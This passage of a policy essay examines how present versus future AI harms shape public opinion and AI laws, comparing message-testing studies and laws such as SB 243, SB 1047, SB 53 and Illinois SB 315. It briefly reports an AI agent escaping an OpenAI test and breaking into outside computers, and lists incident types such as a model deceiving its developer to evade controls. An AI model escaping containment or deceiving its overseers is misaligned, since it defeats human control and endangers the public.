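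Even so, the result is consistent with the discounting formula. The incident made a catastrophe easier to believe in, which raises p, the probability that a listener gives it, but did not bring one any closer in time. Moving a harm from ten years away to five increases its present weight by 16 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and by 56 percent on the hyperbolic curve with k = 0.25. Doubling the probability doubles the weight on either curve.

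Belief in AI risk had plenty of room to rise. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, which *Effective AI Outreach* cites, 9 percent of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22 percent thought so for the next 50 years. About 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI in daily life.

A recent incident can thus support a warning about a future risk, as bombed cities did for *The Day After*. Citing one combines present and future harm, which Engagious recommends doing in a fixed order. The speaker begins with familiar complaints such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then describes the incident, then possible catastrophes, and ends with rules that would help. Engagious reports no randomized test comparing this order with any other, so the order may matter less than the incident.

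In July, when few conservatives took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, participants already supported the rules that Engagious proposed. These included federal testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies and tighter export controls on AI chips. Their support did not depend on whether they worried about catastrophe.

In *Credible Threat*, a survey about coronavirus and climate change, people who saw either risk as more threatening were more supportive of government spending on research to reduce it. But research spending obviously costs taxpayers money, while an AI kill switch sounds like common sense to people who never expect to use it. People may not need to be frightened before they agree to a rule that seems to cost them little.

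If that is right, a more frightening message would add little support for such rules, because most people already support them. It could still make people care enough to base their vote on the issue, which the dial tests did not measure. The wording of the request also mattered. Conservatives responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation" because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules. Some conservative men objected that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, although most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

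### Victims, fear and hope

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study that Tabi Ward led for an honors thesis. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, each read one short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or a harmful chatbot. Half of the stories followed a single victim, and the others gave statistics about the scale of the problem.

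Every story increased concern about AI, and the stories about one victim increased it more than the others did. Participants also found those stories more vivid, and the difference in vividness statistically accounted for the difference in concern. The vividness result is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because participants rated vividness themselves and may have called a story vivid because it alarmed them.

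The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only story set in a hypothetical future; the rest came from news reports. One story can't prove that future risks are more compelling than present ones, and a nerve agent is more gruesome than a deepfake regardless of when the story is set. But if a risk had to be present to be compelling, this story should have been among the weakest. Describing one victim is also a way to write about catastrophe without asking readers to imagine eight billion deaths.

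The economist Abel Brodeur tested positive and negative messages about AI and energy use in an online experiment. Negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies for AI-based technology. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. Although energy use is a present harm, Brodeur compared negative messages with positive ones, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of tone than about the effect of framing a risk as present or future.

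Hopeful messages seem to meet the same disbelief as warnings when they promise too much. In a randomized survey of 2,004 British adults, Teneo found that messages about shorter waiting times and better care in the National Health Service persuaded people more than dramatic visions of how AI might transform society. Participants in the American dial tests did not believe claims that AI would bring huge gains in health, food production and the economy, and they rejected the idea of AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. Both Teneo and Engagious found it hard to persuade people with grand predictions, even though Teneo was advising people who want to promote AI and Engagious was looking for ways to restrain it.

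### Separating the date from the harm

Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about jobs and extinction, and Social Change Lab compared messages about data centers and extinction. Neither comparison isolates the effect of timing, because the harms also differ in other ways. Unlike extinction, job loss has happened to people the reader knows. Someone who loses a job can say who is to blame and what would help, whereas a reader of an extinction warning may not know what to ask for. Many people also don't believe that extinction will happen. Messages about jobs would probably still do better than messages about extinction if both harms were set in 2035.

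Studies designed to compare arguments have the same problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. One was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and another was an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about technological dangers in general. The passages differ in author, argument and prose as well as in how soon the danger comes.

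Menon and Zhang's experiment on AI and jobs tests timing more directly than any ranking of themes does, although no version described the jobs as already lost. Earlier dates for the job losses generally raised neither concern nor policy support, so the experiment gives no reason to think that job loss ranks above extinction because it is closer in time.

A researcher who wanted to include the present could choose a harm that has already happened and is likely to get worse, such as an AI system breaking into a hospital's computers. One group would read that it happened last year and another that experts expect it in 2030, with the hospital, patients and proposed rule kept the same. Because the past version will be easier to believe, everyone would then rate how likely such attacks are, so that the researcher could estimate how much of any difference between the groups comes from belief. If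 the true effect were d = 0.1, the study would need about 3,100 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, which is fewer than Social Change Lab recruited.

Testing whether the date matters more for a catastrophe than for an everyday harm would take about four times as many people, roughly 12,500, assuming the two effects differ by the same 0.1. The experiment would have to leave out extinction, since nobody can honestly write the version in which it has already happened. It could instead describe a deadly but survivable catastrophe, such as the release of an AI-designed nerve agent, and participants would learn afterward that the story was invented.

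## What AI laws have responded to

In the fall of 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI laws about two weeks apart. One followed the suicides of two teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Lawmakers wrote the other to prevent catastrophes that have never happened, which shows that legislators don't act only on harm they can already see.

### Deepfakes, chatbots and data centers

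The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including convincing AI-generated fakes (deepfakes). Congress passed it on April 28, 2025, and President Trump signed it three weeks later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Republican senator Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar championed it. Honigman's *The Take it Down Act* lists victim advocates, technology companies and law enforcement groups among the law's supporters. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), which enforces this requirement.

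California's chatbot law, SB 243, responded to the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made it and testified for the bill at several hearings, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. Padilla, who wrote the bill, argued in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) that the boy's death made it "evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children".

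The state Senate first passed the bill in June 2025, by 28 votes to 5. In August a second case became public. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had killed himself in April after long conversations with ChatGPT. Padilla described Raine's death in a letter to every member of the legislature (Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025)). In September the Senate approved the final version by 33 votes to 3.

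The letter may have won votes, but the bill had also become weaker. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* shows that the early version required companies to conduct regular audits. The Assembly removed outside audits, exempted some products and delayed the start date. Lawmakers also dropped a ban on rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them talking. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that chatbot addiction was not clearly serious enough to justify such a restriction on speech. It also objected to the bill's rules on suicide, but lawmakers kept those. The deaths did more to protect the rules on suicide than the rules on chatbot dependence, which is a gradual harm.

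Under the final law, companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, including referring them to a crisis line. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

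In September 2026, Newsom signed more child-safety laws, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Lawmakers thus returned to some of the concern about dependence that they had set aside in 2025. A photograph in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Adam Raine's mother seated between two legislators, holding a picture of her son.

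In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict building data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centers lost 40 of the 41 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026) lists energy bills, land use and economic effects among voters' concerns. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) also describes anger over pollution.

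Voters in these elections were acting on a forecast, even though the votes look like the clearest example of people responding to a present harm. Restricting construction mostly prevents harm from buildings that don't exist yet. The forecast was easy to believe because voters could look at their own electricity bills and at data centers in other towns. The near-unanimous result probably exaggerates national opposition to data centers, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized.

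### Two California bills about catastrophe

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. It would also have required an independent audit every year from 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) justified these rules by forecasting that "future development in artificial intelligence" might help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

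Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he contrasted it with more than a dozen bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks", and wrote that any California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, even though his call for evidence sounds like a demand for present harm. His complaint that the bill overlooked smaller models was itself a forecast, since he argued that they might prove even more dangerous. Wiener replied, in a statement published by the California State Senate, that AI companies themselves acknowledged the risks were "real and rapidly increasing".

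A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. The evidence for a catastrophe still consisted of forecasts. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators wrote of "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) cited no accident or attack, relying instead on a report he had asked AI experts to write after the veto.

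The duties had changed much more than the forecast. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It has no ban on releasing a dangerous model, no shutdown requirement and no audits. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls it a "weaker sequel". (The center's sister organization had sponsored SB 1047.)

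These two bills are the closest AI law has come to an experiment that holds the framing constant. They had the same author, went to the same governor and described the danger in much the same way, but only the less demanding one became law. Other things changed that year, including the AI models themselves, and the experts' report gave Newsom a respectable reason to change his position. Still, the comparison suggests that a forecast can support a law that requires little. Americans' readiness to give up aerosol sprays suggested the same in the case of ozone.

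### Events in support of a forecast

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in late 2025. Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* opens with definitions and contains no findings, so evidence of the sponsors' reasons has to come from their public statements.

The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said at the signing that the harms were not theoretical. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that he cited an AI-inspired mass shooting, an AI-assisted attack on a town's water and drainage utility, and a model called Mythos that Anthropic had considered too dangerous a cyberweapon to release to the public. Padilla had also argued from events, but his bill addressed the events he cited, whereas Didech's examples fit his law loosely. A shooting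 by someone who took inspiration from a chatbot, for example, would not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

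Didech's examples made the forecast easier to believe, though they weren't examples of what it predicted. Engagious found the same effect in its dial tests, where a real hacking incident, an AI agent's escape from an OpenAI test in July, made warnings of catastrophe more plausible to conservatives. But Illinois senators had already passed the bill in May.

Support from OpenAI and Anthropic also helped Illinois's SB 315, which only five senators and no House members voted against. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. The companies wanted a national framework instead of conflicting state laws, and the Illinois bill was at least consistent with the California law it was modeled on. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits, arguing that auditors had no national standards to apply.

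The European Union's AI Act also covers both kinds of harm. The European Commission's 2021 proposal focused on particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. European lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT, not after a disaster. The Act assumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American states. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers actual and reasonably foreseeable harmful effects, so the Commission doesn't have to choose between present and future harms.

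Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Under the Act's timetable, those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, which cover more familiar harms, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. It did not propose postponing the duties on systemic risk.

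### Which laws came faster

The time the California laws took to pass mostly reflects the state's legislative calendar, which puts most final votes in late summer and signatures soon after. The laws took about the same time whichever kind of harm they addressed. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, less than nine months after legislators introduced it, and signed SB 243 about six months after its first committee vote.

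Measured from the start of each problem, the two laws again took about the same time. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, the month Wiener introduced SB 1047, and each law came about 20 months later. The chatbot law took only a year if measured from October 2024, when Garcia's lawsuit brought her son's death to public attention. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) shows that legislators amended the bill ten times before Newsom vetoed it.

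Official dates can also be useless for measuring how quickly a law passed. SB 315 officially took more than 17 months, but it began as technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. Senators later replaced the whole text with the AI law, and the governor signed it less than seven weeks after they passed it. The Take It Down Act became law 11 months after it was first introduced in June 2024, which is fast for Congress. Congress had passed nothing comparable on catastrophic risk by then, so present harm seems to have had an advantage at the federal level.

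The laws differ more clearly in what they require.

| Law | Harm | Independent audits | What companies must report to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Intimate images, including deepfakes | None | Nothing routinely |
| SB 243, California | Suicide and other harm to chatbot users | Removed before passage | Yearly figures from July 2027 |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Catastrophe | Yearly from 2026 | Incidents that raise the risk of catastrophe |
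| SB 53, California | Catastrophe | None | Critical incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | Catastrophe | None | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Catastrophe | Yearly from 2028 | Critical incidents within 72 hours |

The laws on present harms specify what companies must do about a particular image or conversation, while the laws on catastrophe mostly require companies to write down what they intend to do and then do it. This is partly because nobody yet knows which precautions would prevent a catastrophe, whereas a requirement to take down a photograph is easy to understand.

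SB 53 met somewhat more opposition than SB 243, the chatbot bill. The final Senate vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 33 to 3 on SB 243 two days earlier. But Illinois legislators were nearly unanimous about catastrophic risk, so the subject doesn't always reduce support.

### Whether a narrow law reaches a wider risk

So far, tools such as audits and incident reports have come from bills about catastrophe, although some campaigners hope that laws on deepfakes or chatbots will give governments tools of this kind to use against catastrophe later. SB 1047 included annual audits, SB 53 left them out, and Illinois brought them back. Lawmakers removed audits from SB 243, California's chatbot bill, even though it followed two deaths. Illinois also copied California's definitions of catastrophic risk and of a critical incident almost word for word,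 but took nothing similar from SB 243.

Laws on present harms have instead led to further laws on similar harms. California moved from suicide procedures in 2025 to limits on chatbot sessions in 2026, again to protect children. Padilla predicted that SB 243 would be a "bedrock for further regulation", and he was right about chatbot rules for children. The annual figures on suicidal users could also help researchers study dependence on chatbots, which otherwise leaves few records. But the figures will go to a suicide prevention office, whose staff have no reason to examine whether a model could help somebody make a nerve agent.

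Local votes on data centers address catastrophic risk even less directly. A town that refuses a building permit still can't inspect an AI model, and the company can build in the next county. The votes may matter more as a signal. After the election, Senator Ed Markey said that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", according to Stanciuc. A congressional committee that demands documents about electricity could also ask about safety tests.

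The laws on catastrophe have gaps of their own. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report:

- someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or steals or alters them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

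Only the last of these lets officials learn of a danger before it hurts anyone. If someone stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical incident until somebody was hurt. The escape of OpenAI's agent from a test, after which it broke into outside computers, would probably have counted only if the agent had also deceived its developer. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, to include thefts, escapes and failures of control that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Newsom asked for evidence when he vetoed that bill, and the near misses reported under it would have been a good source.

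SB 53 makes up for some of this. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. But the summaries reflect the developers' own judgments, and the law keeps them confidential.

Illinois's audits would give officials a limited outside view. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an auditor, who must know about the safety of advanced models and have no financial interest in the developer, checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for its safety plan. Scott Wisor, whose organization Secure AI helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its plan exactly and still release something risky. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that needs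 an audit.

The audits could still spread beyond Illinois. The state will let developers follow federal rules instead of its own only if those rules also require independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them. But a company that has to hire an auditor for Illinois must also publish a redacted copy of the report, which people in every state can read.

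None of the state laws on catastrophe would cover gradual harm, because they require the damage to come from a single incident. If 51 people died in separate cases after talking to the same chatbot, their deaths would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53. A slow fall in hiring would not count either, however large the total loss. Campaigners worried about gradual disempowerment can't rely on these laws.

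A narrow law might also do harm by letting legislators feel that they have dealt with AI. That didn't happen in California in 2025, when the same legislators passed the chatbot bill and SB 53 within three days of each other. But this is only one legislature in one year, and an unusual number of its members and staff had already spent a year arguing about SB 1047.

### How AI issues reach politicians and divide them

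Legislators hear about AI through arguments that others have already framed. Schiff studied about 4.9 million tweets about AI from the public and 1,477 from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019, and found that Congress followed the public on the economic side of AI but not on ethics. One possible reason is that members of Congress were already discussing ethics more than the public was. By Schiff's counts, it came up in 28 percent of their AI tweets and 5 percent of the public's.

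The economic frame in that study was mainly about innovation and growth, so the study doesn't show that complaints about lost jobs or electricity bills will influence Congress in the same way. The tweets also predate ChatGPT, and Schiff didn't track catastrophic risk as a separate frame.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked why the parties cooperated on AI in the early years. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Neither party owned the issue yet, and academics whom both sides trusted helped explain the issue. A rule about an algorithm might also belong to insurance, policing or education, so a sponsor could pick the field where the parties fought least, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping".

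Cooperation between the parties became harder as AI issues were tied to topics already associated with one party, as lobbyists organized, and as bills moved from studying AI to restricting it. Campaigners therefore have reason to consider a harm's political history as well as whether it has happened yet. Protecting children from chatbots and women from fake nude images appeals to both parties. Biased policing software is just as much a present harm, but it raises an old argument about race and crime. A catastrophe that has never happened has no such history, which may be one reason Republicans in Illinois were willing to vote for SB 315.

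Opposition to data centers could remain broad or become partisan. Voters in very different places rejected them, but in Texas, Democrats made them part of a partisan campaign. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that may cost the state about $3.3 billion. The Democrat who won the governorship had called on her Republican opponent to halt data center construction. If Republicans come to see opposition to data centers as a Democratic cause, some may become less receptive to other AI rules.

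Party control also limits what we can learn about framing from the laws that passed. Democrats controlled all three states that passed laws on catastrophic risk, and both sponsors of SB 53 were Democrats. Enacted laws are also a small and unusual sample. States considered about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, and Jacobson and colleagues began with only the 19 that were enacted. If forecasts are common among the bills that died in committee, a study of enacted laws will overstate how persuasive forecasts are. Researchers could code the sponsors' statements for all of these bills, then compare bills with similar duties and party support to see whether those whose sponsors cited events passed more often than those whose sponsors cited forecasts.
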